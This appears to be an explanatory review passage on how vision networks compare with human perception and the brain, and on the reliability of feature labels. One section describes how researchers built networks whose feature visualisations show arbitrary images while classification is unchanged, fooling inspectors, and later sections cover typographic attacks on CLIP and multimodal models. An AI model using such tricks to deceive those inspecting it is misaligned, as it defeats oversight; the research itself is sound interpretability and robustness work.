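In *Exploring Perceptual Straightness in Learned Visual Representations*, Harrington, DuTell and colleagues (2023) tested networks on video. As a video plays, its pixel values trace a path through the space of all images, and this path usually bends sharply. Earlier experiments suggest that human perception straightens this path, which could make it easier to predict what happens next.

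The researchers measured how much the path bends inside a network. If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the network's activity for three successive frames, the curvature is the angle between the steps x₂ − x₁ and x₃ − x₂. It is 0 degrees if the activity keeps changing in the same direction and 90 degrees if the second step is at right angles to the first. They averaged this angle over the whole video.

Ordinary classifiers generally made the path more curved than it was in the pixels. Every adversarially trained classifier made the path straighter than its ordinary counterpart did, and most made it straighter than it was in the pixels. The adversarially trained classifiers' answers also changed less from frame to frame. Networks designed to withstand blur and other distortions, or small shifts of the image, did not straighten the path in the same way.

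This is a real resemblance, but a network could have it without having any of our concepts. A network that recorded only the average brightness of each frame would follow a perfectly straight path for a video that slowly got brighter. Harrington and colleagues also found that adversarial training did not have the same effect on networks for other tasks, such as dividing a picture into regions, where the output has to follow every movement.

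### What the four views predicted

Training on Stylized-ImageNet reduced networks' texture bias but did not make their metamers more recognisable. Researchers who think networks differ from people because they rely on the wrong cues would have expected it to do both. Salvatore and colleagues found that a network's classes fill fewer dimensions as it resists more attacks, which suggests that its concepts should also become more human-like. Their version of the view has more support, since adversarially trained networks have more recognisable metamers than ordinary ones. Among networks that are already robust, however, further resistance brought no clear improvement in metamers or in agreement with people on controversial images.

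Ilyas and colleagues' view correctly predicts that attacks on adversarially trained networks look more meaningful. A network that can't rely on fragile patterns has to use sturdier ones, and people can see many of those. The view doesn't imply that the sturdier patterns are exactly the ones people use. Metamers are more of a problem for this view. If networks all relied on the same patterns that people can't see, they should often recognise one another's metamers when people can't, but they mostly didn't.

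Interference could explain why metamers are specific to each network. A layer that represents 100 features in 20 dimensions must produce the same activity for many combinations of features, so a jumble of faint features could produce the same activity as a photograph. The same jumble would not match the photograph in another network whose features overlap differently. Feather and colleagues did not test this explanation, and the evidence that adversarial training reduces superposition is mixed.

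A substantial gap between people and networks remained when Reznik and colleagues made the comparison fairer by giving people unlimited time and the same two labels as the networks. Critics of the comparison would expect these conditions to shrink the gap. The critics were right, however, that people are less immune to attack than researchers had assumed. Fairly small changes to an image can alter what most people see in it if a suitable network guides the attack.

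Adversarial training may change the cues a network uses, its reliance on faint patterns and the overlap between its features all at once, so comparing robust networks with ordinary ones can't show which change matters. An experiment could vary these changes separately. Researchers would train many copies of one network design, some normally, some adversarially, some on images in which texture is useless, and some with much wider layers. They would check that the wider layers reduced the overlap between features. A separate group of networks would be used to make the controversial images, so that the way the images were made did not predetermine any copy's score. People would then classify those images and every copy's metamers.

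If the wider copies came closest to people, interference would be the most likely explanation. If the copies trained without useful texture came closest, the most likely explanation would be the choice of cues, and if only adversarial training helped, it would be the fragile patterns. All the copies might still fall well short of people. Reznik and colleagues suggest trying classifiers that learn what the images in each category look like as a whole, instead of only how to tell one category from another. On small images, such classifiers have already predicted people's answers better than conventional ones, but nobody has tested them in this way on images as varied as ImageNet's.

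## Do newer networks see shape as people do?

Baker and colleagues found no sign that two early convolutional networks used the global shape of an object. Many newer networks are transformers, which can relate distant parts of an image more easily. They also learn from far larger collections, often from captions instead of category labels, or from images alone. Any of these changes could have led networks to use global shape. Shape bias is a poor test of this, because a network's score also rises when it gets worse at recognizing textures.

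### The object anagram test

In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), Doshi, Konkle and colleagues built a test that a network can't pass just by ignoring texture. The test uses pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces, which might form a wolf in one picture and an elephant in the other.

They made the pairs with a diffusion model, a network that turns random noise into a picture by removing the noise a little at a time, guided by a description. At each step the model estimated the noise twice, once with the picture described as a wolf and once with its pieces rearranged and described as an elephant. The program put the pieces of the second estimate back in their original order, combined it with the first, and used the result to remove some of the noise. By the end, both arrangements looked like animals painted in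 black on grey.

The test has 72 pairs and nine animals. The Configural Shape Score is the share of pairs in which a network names both animals correctly. A network that guessed at random would get each animal right 1 time in 9 and both right 1 time in 81, or 1.2%. A network that ignored the arrangement of the pieces would give the same answer to both pictures, so it would score zero even if it got one picture right in every pair.

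| Network | How it learned | Configural Shape Score |
|---|---|---|
| BagNet-17 | Labels, using only 17-pixel squares | 1.4% |
| BagNet-33 | Labels, using only 33-pixel squares | 5.5% |
| ResNet-50 | Labels | 16.7% |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Labels | 23.6% |
| DINOv2-B/14 (transformer) | Images alone | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 (transformer) | Images with text | 77.8% |
| EVA-CLIP G/14 (transformer) | Images with text | 77.8% |

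Doshi and colleagues tested 86 trained networks and showed the same pictures to people for 750 milliseconds each, followed by noise. The best networks came close to the human score. Rearranging the pieces also creates new patterns where they meet, and the BagNets' scores help check whether a network could do well by using those patterns alone. BagNets can detect the patterns but not the overall arrangement, and they scored little better than guessing.

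The two ViT-B/16 networks have similar accuracy on ImageNet, at 76.35% for the one trained on labels and 74.96% for SigLIP. But the label-trained network recognised both animals in 17 of the 72 pairs, while SigLIP recognised both in 56. Accuracy on ordinary photographs is evidently a poor measure of whether a network uses the arrangement of parts.

Counting pairs makes the gap wider than it would be for single pictures. If a network's success on one picture in a pair didn't depend on its success on the other, the scores would correspond to recognising about 49% and 88% of the pictures. The networks also differ in more than their training goal. SigLIP learned from a huge collection of captioned web images, which probably included many paintings. Its answers came from matching each picture to the animals' names, whereas the other network's came from its scores for ImageNet classes. Some of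 the other network's failures may reflect unfamiliarity with paintings.

A second analysis makes it less likely that this is the whole explanation. Doshi and colleagues measured how similar the networks' internal activity was for pictures with the same pieces but different animals, and for pictures with the same animal but different pieces. In ResNet-50, pictures with the same pieces produced more similar activity in every layer. The same was true of EVA-CLIP's early layers, but the animal began to affect the similarity just past the middle layers, and by the last layers sharing the same pieces made no difference. ResNet-50 was therefore responding consistently to the pieces, not simply being confused by the paintings.

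### Why raising shape bias barely helps

Doshi and colleagues also tested three methods of raising shape bias: training on images with painted textures (as Geirhos and colleagues had done), adversarial training, and letting only the most active units in each layer pass on their activity. All three raised shape bias substantially but had little or no effect on the anagram score.

A network trained on painted textures can learn to rely on global shape instead of texture, but it can also rely on small pieces of outline, such as an ear or a paw. Relying on either will produce more answers that match the shape in a cue-conflict image. When Doshi and colleagues mapped which parts of an image most affected the answers of a ResNet-50 trained this way, the map often highlighted small fragments rather than the whole object.

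The researchers even raised shape bias without changing the networks. When they removed the texture from the background of the cue-conflict images and left only the textured object, ordinary networks' shape-bias scores rose about as much as training with painted textures had raised scores on the standard images.

Across the 86 networks, shape bias and the anagram score correlated at 0.64, so each accounts for about 41% of the variation in the other. The anagram score predicted other abilities better than shape bias did. Its correlation with resistance to noise was 0.81, compared with 0.62 for shape bias, and its correlation with reliance on the object instead of the background was 0.76, compared with 0.32. A network that learned from more varied images might do better on everything, so these correlations don't show that using global shape causes the other improvements.

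### Blocking long-range attention

To test whether DINOv2 needs self-attention between distant patches to solve the anagrams, Doshi and colleagues blocked some of the connections between patches without retraining the network. DINOv2 divides an image into a 16 by 16 grid of patches. In one condition, each patch in a chosen layer could draw only on patches within one or two steps, an area at most about as wide as one anagram piece. In the other condition, it could draw only on patches farther away.

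Restricting a middle layer to nearby patches sharply lowered the anagram score, while restricting it to distant patches changed little or nothing. The first and last layers were less sensitive. In both conditions, the part of the network that summarises the image for the classifier could still draw on every patch. The drop therefore suggests that distant patches have to affect one another before the network summarises the image, perhaps so that it can treat the same dark curve as a trunk in one picture and a tail in another.

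However, the first condition blocks about 95% of the connections and the second only about 5%, because a patch and its neighbours within two steps make up at most 13 of the 256 patches. Blocking a random 95% would show how much of the damage comes from losing distant connections in particular and how much from losing so many. The ViT-B/16 trained on labels is a partial control, because restricting it to nearby patches did less harm. It also has a low anagram score, as one would expect if the successful networks use long-range connections.

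### Outlines and silhouettes

Networks still do worse than people when a picture contains little except shape. *KI hat gravierende Schwächen beim Erkennen von Formen* (2026), an article in the Swiss newspaper Südostschweiz, describes an experiment in which Kato, He and colleagues compared people with more than 200 networks on altered versions of 240 pictures from 48 everyday categories. Some versions were black silhouettes, some showed only a texture, and some filled the frame with many small copies of the object, which kept the details but removed the outline. The networks consistently did worse than people on the silhouettes, and no network reproduced the human pattern across all the versions.

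*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* tested people and five leading networks on images where only an outline indicated the object's shape and the texture inside it conflicted with that shape. The networks classified the object correctly by shape in 35% of trials and by texture in 27%. People got the shape right in 87% of trials when asked for the shape, and the texture right in 56% when asked for the texture. The networks received no such instruction, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But even the networks' shape and texture answers together make up only about 61% of trials, well below people's 87% for shape alone.

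Training on more images seems to help networks recognise objects from their outlines. *Contour integration in humans and CNNs* (Herzog, Lonnqvist and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 50 people and 1,038 networks tried to recognise objects, such as bananas and shovels, from broken-up outlines. An earlier paper by the same team, *Contour Integration Underlies Human-Like Vision* (2025), reported that most networks did barely better than guessing, while people did well even when much of the outline was missing. Only networks trained on about five billion images began to approach human performance.

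These results are compatible with the high anagram scores. An anagram picture contains painted details, so a network can recognise something like an eye or a leg and then use its position. A silhouette has no such details. The best newer networks may have learned how familiar parts fit together without becoming as good as people at recognising an object from its contour alone.

### Training on what a child would see

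A child needs far fewer than five billion images. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) tested whether the kind of experience matters more than the amount. Newborns see blurrily, with little contrast or colour, and their sight improves over years, whereas networks normally train on sharp photographs from the start.

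The researchers combined decades of measurements of human sight from birth to age 25 and wrote a program that degrades the training images to match sight at each age. It blurs the images, weakens their colours and removes faint contrasts. To remove contrasts, it treats an image as a sum of wave patterns, from broad to fine, and deletes the patterns weaker than a threshold. All three effects fade during training. In one version, each pass through the training images represents two months, so reaching age 25 takes 150 passes. The researchers then tested every network on sharp images.

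They trained ResNet-50s on ecoset, which has 1.5 million photographs in 565 everyday categories. With ordinary training, shape bias was 34% and accuracy was 63.0%. A mild version of the diet raised shape bias to 70% and accuracy to 65.0%. A stronger version raised shape bias to 83% but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, and the version that most favoured shape reached 90%. Adults score about 96% and children aged four to six about 88%. Human-like shape bias therefore doesn't require an enormous collection of images, but past a certain point increasing it lowers accuracy.

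Lu and colleagues also tested the image changes separately and in combination. Blur alone raised shape bias only to 41%, and blur with weakened colour to 44%, while removing faint contrasts was enough to raise it to 73%. All three together raised it to 85%. The network gave fewer answers that matched the shape when the researchers used the same degraded images but shuffled the order of the simulated ages.

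Jang and Tong had put more weight on blur in *Improved modeling of human vision by incorporating robustness to blur in convolutional neural networks* (2024). They pointed out that people see blurred images throughout life, because vision is poor away from the centre of gaze and the eye is often out of focus. Networks they trained on a mixture of clear and blurred images became more sensitive to shape and predicted neural responses better than ordinary ones. Both studies suggest that part of the difference between people and networks comes from what they have seen, as Hermann and colleagues argued, but they differ on whether poor vision has to come first in learning or only has to be frequent enough.

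Lu and colleagues show that strong contrasts mostly carry the overall structure of an object, while faint ones carry texture. Removing faint contrasts may therefore raise shape bias in the same way as painted textures, by making texture less useful without teaching a network to put the parts together.

Another of their tests addresses this concern. It uses 6,874 scenes whose elements together form one of 16 abstract shapes, as when the houses and trees of a village form a face. An ordinary ResNet-50 named the hidden shape 8.7% of the time and one trained on painted textures 14.3%, but one trained on the diet most favourable to shape reached 36.2%. This suggests that the diet does more than suppress texture. The network also beat much larger systems, including GPT-4o at 15.2% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 21.2%, though both have since had several successors. Even so, it missed nearly two-thirds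 of the shapes, which people find easily. It looks much less like people on this test than on shape bias, where it scored about 90%.

### Training on human judgements of similarity

In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2025) trained networks directly to agree with people about which objects are alike. They started from a large set of judgements in which people saw three objects and picked the odd one out.

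A network can do this task by comparing its internal activity for the three images. Let s₁₂ be the similarity between images 1 and 2, and so on for the other pairs. In the usual model of such judgements, the probability that image 3 is the odd one out is

e^(s₁₂) / (e^(s₁₂) + e^(s₁₃) + e^(s₂₃)).

If the similarities are 2, 1 and 0, the network picks image 3 with 67% probability. Training adjusts the similarities to make people's choices more probable.

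Human judgements cover only a small range of images, so Muttenthaler and colleagues first trained one network to imitate those judgements. They then used its outputs on many more images to retrain other networks. The retrained networks matched people's judgements more closely on both broad differences, such as between animals and vehicles, and finer ones. They also did better on several standard tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of image.

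This makes a network organise its categories more as people do, but it doesn't require the network to see shape as people do. Someone might group a dolphin with a cow because both are mammals, though a dolphin is shaped more like a shark. A network could learn to make the same choice while still recognising the dolphin by its skin.

### Accuracy and the match with the brain

If networks were coming to see as people do, we might expect them to get better at predicting activity in the visual system too. Researchers test this by fitting formulas like those in the experiments on steering neurons and measuring how much of the variation in neurons' responses a network's features account for.

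Progress has stalled by this measure. Mineault (2026), in *Platonic Representations in visual cortex*, notes that networks account for only about half the variation in the inferotemporal cortex, a figure that has been similar for ten years. According to Mineault, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) found that networks with an ImageNet accuracy above about 70% account for less of this variation and agree less with human judgements.

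This is evidence against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, at least if it extends to the brain. According to the hypothesis, networks trained on enough varied data converge on the same way of representing the world. If brains represent the world this way too, networks should keep becoming more like them as they get larger and more accurate.

The evidence on behaviour is less uniform. Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) found that networks' agreement with human behaviour kept improving with more data, while their match with neurons levelled off. Results can also depend on the behavioural test, since a network could well get better at object anagrams while its judgements on another task drifted away from people's.

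In *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence Between Brains and DINOv3*, Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample to the stall. They trained versions of one transformer that differed in size, amount of training and type of image, then compared them with recordings of human brain activity. The largest versions, trained longest on the kind of photographs people take, matched the brain best. Varying one factor at a time is a cleaner test of scale than comparing published networks that differ in many ways. But the study covers only one family of networks, and brain scans average over many neurons.

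Size and accuracy may be the wrong things to look at. Hebart (2026), in *Characterizing Universal Object Representations Across Vision Models*, reduced the similarities that 162 networks find between objects to a small number of dimensions and counted how often each recurred across networks. The common dimensions were easier to interpret and had more to do with what an image depicts. Networks with more of them were better at predicting human similarity judgements and activity in the monkeys' inferotemporal cortex. But size, accuracy, design, training data and training goal all failed to explain why these dimensions emerged.

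Networks may also represent much that a brain does not. Mineault reports that Muzellec and Kar (2026) tried to predict networks' features from the activity of neurons and found this harder than predicting the activity of neurons from networks' features. Adversarially trained networks were easier to predict, as one would expect if some of the extra features are the fragile patterns that Ilyas and colleagues described. Recording too few neurons could also explain part of the asymmetry, since a feature may depend on cells that nobody measured.

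### Texture in the visual cortex

Parts of the human visual cortex also seem to respond to something like texture, so a good match with the visual cortex would not prove that a network sees whole objects. Jagadeesh and Gardner showed this in *Texture-like representation of objects in human visual cortex* (2022), using synthetic images that kept the complex features of a photographed object but scrambled their positions. People could easily pick out the real object among the scrambled versions. The researchers could not do the same from brain scans alone of regions that respond to particular categories of object. A model of the monkey's inferotemporal cortex and networks trained on ImageNet also failed.

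Noisy scans can't easily explain the failure, since the same brain activity predicted how people sorted images into categories. Jagadeesh and Gardner could also recover the right arrangement from these regions when they weighted the activity differently for each image. They concluded that the regions supply a flexible set of texture-like features, from which the rest of the brain can learn to recognise objects. The networks that Hermann and colleagues studied similarly held more information about shape than their answers used, although people do use the arrangement.

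Texture-like features may be most of what networks and the visual cortex have in common. In *Deep Neural Networks Are Predictive of Neural Data Through Textures*, Loke, Soerensen and colleagues (2024) recorded electrical activity from the scalps of 57 people and tried to predict it with five network designs. They gave the networks either the original images or synthetic versions with the same textures. Features from the synthetic versions predicted people's responses just as well as those from the originals, so anything the networks had extracted from the objects' overall form evidently added nothing to the prediction.

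*Shared texture-like representations, not global form, underlie deep neural network alignment* (August 2026) draws the same conclusion about human visual processing in general. It starts from the observation that better object recognition does not reliably make a network better at predicting neural responses. This could be because older networks already had most of the texture-like features that the cortex uses. A newer network that learned how parts fit together would then become more accurate without predicting those responses any better. In that case, networks could have made real progress in seeing shape despite the stall that Linsley and colleagues describe.

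"Texture-like" here means only that a feature ignores arrangement, not that networks perceive textures as people do. Researchers often describe a texture by how strongly pairs of a network's features occur together:

Gᵢⱼ = the sum, over all positions p, of aᵢ(p) × aⱼ(p),

where aᵢ(p) is the activity of feature i at position p. If feature i responds to stripes and feature j to orange, tiger skin gives a high value. Shuffling the positions leaves the sum unchanged, which is why it describes texture and not shape.

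De Paolis, Anselmi and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks*, compared such descriptions from many networks with how people perceive the same textures. They also looked up each network's score on Brain-Score, a standard set of comparisons with primate neurons and behaviour, and found no connection between that score and how well the network matched people's perception of texture. A network can therefore rank among the best models of the visual cortex and still group textures differently from people.

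## Can explanations of a network's concepts be believed?

Comparing a network with people or brains can show how alike they are, but not what any one part of the network stands for. To find that out, interpretability researchers study individual features and give them names. Suppose they find a feature in an image classifier that seems to respond to the ears of dogs, and they label it "dog ear". Anyone who relies on the label has to ask four questions:

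- Does the feature respond to dog ears in ordinary photographs, and to little else?
- Does it hold still when people see no change in an image, and change when they do?
- Does the network use it the way the label implies?
- Are dog ears a suitable thing to look for in this task?

A feature can do well on any one of these and badly on the others.

### How a feature gets a name

The most common way to name a feature is to run a large collection of photographs through the network and look at the few that activate the feature most. If they all show dog ears, the feature gets that name. A program can also choose the name. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses CLIP-Dissect, which has a model trained on images and text pick the best fit from a list of possible concepts, so a feature can only get a name that is on the list.

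The images that activate a feature most strongly usually have more than one thing in common. If they all show spaniels, the feature might respond to ears, to wavy brown fur or to a drooping curve. *From Activation to Intervention* (Gu, Beattie and colleagues, 2026) shows two features that respond to nearly the same parts of the same images, although one represents whether a pattern is present and the other represents how dense it is.

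Feature visualisation creates a new image instead of searching for an existing one. A program starts from random noise and repeatedly follows the gradient, adjusting each pixel's value slightly in the direction that makes the feature more active. Without constraints, the result tends to look like static. Researchers therefore shift, rotate and rescale the image at random between steps, so that only patterns that still activate the feature after these changes build up.

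The picture then depends on the restraints as well as on the feature. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) applied the method to a diffusion model. One feature's picture looked like a muddy crowd under weaker random changes, but stronger ones produced a clear picture of something like a cable. Example images for that feature showed that the cable was right. For another feature, mild changes produced hills and trees, while the strongest left only abstract colour. No setting was best for every feature, and deciding which picture to trust required real images.

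Saliency maps are heat maps of the pixels that influence a network's output for a single image. In the simplest version, the colour of each pixel shows how much a small change to it would alter the network's score for "dog". A bright patch over the dog's ear suggests that the network is sensitive to something there, but doesn't show whether it is the ear's shape or its fur.

Such a map can also miss parts of the image that produced the answer. For example, a network might add up the evidence from both ears but cap the total at 1, with each ear supplying 1. When both ears are visible, the evidence adds up to 2, so a small change to either ear doesn't affect the output and the map is blank over both.

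*Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) notes that many saliency methods failed simple checks. In the best-known check, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers. Some methods still produced much the same map, so the map can't have shown what the network had learned.

### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos and colleagues then asked whether feature visualisation could fail in a similar way. They altered a network so that its visualisations showed whatever they chose, while it classified photographs almost exactly as before.

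They started with a unit F that responds to feathers and a unit D that responds to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, which outputs 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for an image made by feature visualisation. Telling these apart is easy, because a visualisation starts as noise and never comes to look like a photograph. The new unit A combines the three in a way that amounts to

A = max(0, D − kE) + max(0, F − k(1 − E)),

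where k is a large number. For a photograph, E is 1, so the doughnut term falls below zero and drops out, leaving A = F. For a visualisation, E is 0 and A = D. The unit responds to feathers in every photograph, but anyone who visualises it sees a doughnut.

The researchers did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, and could make a unit's visualisation show another unit's class or even the *Mona Lisa*. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell slightly, from 69.1% to 68.7%, because the classifier E sometimes made mistakes. A second method, which needed no classifier, added units that stay inactive for photographs but respond to the much stronger activity that visualisations produce. With these, all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 gave almost the same picture, and accuracy did not change.

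Only someone with access to the network can plant these tricks, so they matter mainly to an outside inspector who doesn't trust the developer. But ordinary networks may also process visualisations and photographs differently. To check, Geirhos and colleagues made a visualisation for each class of an unaltered InceptionV1 and compared the activity each one produced in every layer with the activity from real photographs. On their scale, 1 means the activity is as similar as for two photographs of the same class, and 0 means it is no more similar than for photographs of different classes.

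The similarity was close to 0 through roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. In those layers, the activity produced by a visualisation of a cat was no closer to the activity produced by a cat photograph than to that produced by a pizza photograph. Similarity rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images. Because similarity does rise in the final layers, a visualisation may still show something that those layers respond to. The test covered only output classes in one network.

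They also proved that the problem goes beyond any particular method of drawing the picture. Even a perfect visualisation gives only the images that activate a unit most and least, and the activity for each. Take two very simple units with two inputs between 0 and 1:

- unit 1 = 0.9 × ear + 0.1 × fur
- unit 2 = 0.1 × ear + 0.9 × fur

The weighted sums 0.9 × ear + 0.1 × fur and 0.1 × ear + 0.9 × fur both reach their maximum of 1 when ear and fur are both 1, and their minimum of 0 when both are 0, so their visualisations are identical. Yet for an ear without fur, the first gives 0.9 and the second 0.1. Neural networks are far less constrained than weighted sums, and Geirhos and colleagues show that knowing a network's extremes can't guarantee even a correct guess about whether its output for a new image falls in the upper or lower half of the range.

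The proof supports the researchers' advice to use visualisations to suggest what a feature might stand for, then confirm it by other means. It is about guarantees, so it doesn't show that visualisations usually mislead.

### Predicting the response to a new photograph

A good label should let someone predict how strongly a feature will respond to an image they haven't seen. Gu and colleagues tested this with sparse autoencoder features, which are sparsely active and are extracted from a layer by a second network. They chose 1,000 features for each collection of images. For each feature, they picked five pairs of photographs that the vision network represents as similar but that activate the feature very differently. They then gave a language model, GPT-5.6-Terra, some evidence about the feature and asked which photograph in each pair would activate it more, so guessing would be right half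 the time.

The table gives results for features from DINOv3, a transformer trained without labels. The last row adds pictures that show what changes when the researchers turn the feature down or up. To make these pictures, they alter the network's internal activity along the feature's direction and use a decoder to turn it back into an image.

| Evidence about the feature | NABirds | CUB (birds) | Cars | ImageNet |
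|---|---|---|---|---|
| A description in words | 62.8% | 59.0% | 61.5% | 74.1% |
| Images that activate it most | 66.3% | 64.3% | 67.4% | 74.7% |
| The same, plus images that activate it little | 73.0% | 70.3% | 73.2% | 76.9% |
| The same, plus pictures with the feature turned down and up | 74.8% | 71.4% | 74.3% | 76.2% |

GPT-5.6-Terra wrote the descriptions from the top images, but it still did better when it could look at the images. Its descriptions left out some of what the feature responds to, and they left out the most for birds and cars, where features respond to details that have no everyday name. Seeing what the feature ignores helped most, which makes sense if the top images fit several explanations.

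Even with the best evidence, about a quarter of the predictions were wrong, although the two members of each pair differed strongly in how they activated the feature. Gu and colleagues did not compare the language model with people on this test, so the model may have caused some of the errors.

A feature may also depend on the autoencoder that found it. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, often fewer than half of the features reappear when researchers retrain the autoencoder from a different random start. Frequent features with a clear meaning tend to return, while rare ones vary much more. A "dog ear" feature that appeared in only one of five autoencoders would be weak evidence that the network itself has that concept.

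### Changes that people do not see

A feature can pass every check on ordinary photographs and still be easy to fool. Suppose that the "dog ear" feature fires when

ear + 50 × speckle

is greater than 0.5. Here "ear" is 1 if the image shows a dog's ear and 0 if not, and "speckle" is a faint pattern that has nothing to do with dogs. In ordinary photographs, speckle averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 0.002, so the second term typically adds or subtracts about 0.1. If it follows a bell curve, it has to be five standard deviations from its average to cause a mistake, which happens in about one photograph in 3.5 million. A researcher who checked all 1.3 million ImageNet training images would most likely find no errors.

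An attacker can make the feature fire on a photograph of a teapot by raising speckle by just 0.012, which adds 0.6. Lowering speckle by the same amount stops the feature from firing on a photograph of a spaniel. The label was accurate for unaltered photographs, but it doesn't predict how the feature behaves under attack.

Adversarial attacks affect the features that researchers name. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* includes a preliminary test on CLIP, using autoencoders that rewrite 768 numbers as 49,152 possible features. The researchers successfully attacked images that CLIP had classified correctly, using changes of up to about five brightness steps. They then replaced one layer's activity with the version an autoencoder rebuilt from its features, and ran the rest of the network on it.

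In three of the four layers tested, accuracy with the rebuilt activity was 99% on the original images but only 1–2% on the attacked ones. With random noise, it was 98%. The later layers received only the information in the features, so the attack must have changed the features enough to change CLIP's answer. In the deepest of the four layers, accuracy was higher on the attacked images, at 11%, but lower on the originals, at 86%.

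The test doesn't show which features changed. A few large errors could be responsible, or many small ones, as the interference account predicts. Gorton and Lewis found a sharp rise in active features in an attacked ResNet-18, which suggests many errors. A particular "dog ear" feature might still not have changed, so each label needs its own test.

A feature's activation can also stay the same when it should change. If the "dog ear" feature fires on a photograph of a dog, it will also fire on a metamer that matches the photograph's activity in the feature's layer, even if the metamer looks like static to a person.

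### CLIP's multimodal neurons

The most famous case of a label exposing a weakness comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021), which studied individual neurons in a version of CLIP. The researchers named neurons by looking at feature visualisations and the images that activated each neuron most strongly. OpenAI, which built CLIP, reported that most of the neurons were easy to interpret. One responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. OpenAI compared it to a neuron found in the human brain that responded to photographs of the actor Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name.

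Another neuron seemed to stand for finance. It responded to piggy banks and also to the characters "$$$". If CLIP uses that neuron to recognise piggy banks, then writing dollar signs on a picture of something else should make it answer "piggy bank". The researchers tried this on a picture of a dog, and CLIP gave that answer. Labelling the neuron "finance" had let them predict a specific mistake that they couldn't have predicted from CLIP's accuracy.

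Words alone can have the same effect. The Decoder describes an apple that CLIP recognised as an iPod because of a handwritten note with the word "iPod" on it. Studying the neurons contributed less to this attack, however. According to the paper's list of contributions, Alec Radford proposed such attacks after the team discovered that CLIP used text to classify images. Studying the neurons then helped to explain the weakness and suggest new versions of the attack.

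A later paper, *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025), tested the explanation by intervening. The researchers found features that responded when they added a misleading word to an ImageNet photograph, then suppressed those features. On three collections of images with misleading words, accuracy rose from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%. So CLIP does use these features to read, as their label implies. The modest gains on the first two collections suggest that much of the written information also reaches CLIP's output by other routes.

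Some human concepts don't have their own neuron. OpenAI's researchers noticed that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, and sometimes the neighbourhood, but they never found a San Francisco neuron. They suspect that a combination of neurons encodes the information. A list of neurons can therefore be labelled accurately and still leave out information the network has learned.

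### How later models handle misleading words

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, photographed hundreds of kinds of object, each next to a sticky note with an unrelated word on it. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note, for example between "clock" and "taxi". For comparison, the researchers covered the writing in the note's colour. The visible word lowered accuracy by an average of 26 percentage points across 99 models of CLIP's general type.

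| Model | Word covered | Word visible |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-L/14-336, from OpenAI | 99.2% | 33.9% |
| LLaVA 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% |
| LLaVA 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% |

Given a choice between the word and the object, OpenAI's CLIP chose the word about twice as often. Guessing would give 50%. Versions of one smaller design scored from 68% to 92%, depending on the image collection they were trained on.

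The two LLaVA models are the most informative because both receive their images through the CLIP network in the top row. They add a language model that interprets what CLIP passes on, and the larger one recovered most of the lost accuracy. CLIP's internal activity must therefore still hold a good deal of information about the object, even when CLIP's own answer is based on the word.

GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 have since had several successors, and naming both candidates in the question gives a strong hint. But the weakness persists in models that use CLIP alone. In November 2026, Liu, Ye and colleagues could still improve accuracy under such attacks by up to 46.9% by suppressing the parts of the network that carry written information (*Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*). This lowered ordinary accuracy by no more than 1%.

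### The bee and the traffic light

Ordinary adversarial examples don't help much in naming a network's concepts, because the changes look like noise. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, made attacks that people can describe. They adjusted the internal activity of BigGAN, an image generator, rather than changing pixels directly, until it produced a small patch that made a ResNet-50 give a chosen wrong answer. They rewarded patches for working on many different photographs and in different places, and for looking like a real object of some other class, so that the patch wouldn't simply be a picture of the wrong answer.

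One patch that made the network classify bees as flies contained coloured circles. This suggested that the network associates coloured circles with flies, perhaps because of flies' eyes. To test this, the researchers pasted a photograph of a traffic light, which also has coloured circles, into a photograph of a bee. The network gave "bee" a probability of 55% before the change and "fly" a probability of 97% after it.

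The traffic light had not been optimised, so the description "coloured circles" had captured something the network uses. For comparison, Casper and colleagues pasted in small photographs of the target class itself, covering a sixteenth of the image. Averaged over many classes, these gave the target a probability of only 0.24%, so they were usually far less effective than a well-chosen image of something else. However, the bee was an easy case because the network's classification of it was already uncertain, and one example doesn't show how often a description leads to a paste that works.

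The finance neuron and the coloured circles both support the use of readable labels. In each case, a person used the label to think of an image that nobody had tried, and the network failed on it as predicted. This is much stronger evidence for a label than its fit to the images people used to choose it.

### Human likeness as a standard

These successes depended on the network's concept being close enough to a human one for a person to reason with it. Someone who knows that a feature responds to money can guess how dollar signs will affect the network. Nobody could make such a guess about a feature that responds to a faint, nameless pattern, even though an explanation that omits the pattern would not be faithful to the network. Human-like concepts are therefore useful to people who have to anticipate a network's mistakes.

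Whether people can name a concept is a poor test of whether it suits the task. The metal token that helped a network predict pneumonia is a concept people easily understand. But even if a "metal token" feature fired on every token and nothing else, resisted every attack and affected the answer exactly as its label implies, it would still be the wrong thing to use for diagnosis. The faint patterns in tissue images that Mouton and colleagues studied have no name, yet they help to identify the tissue as long as the images come from the same source.

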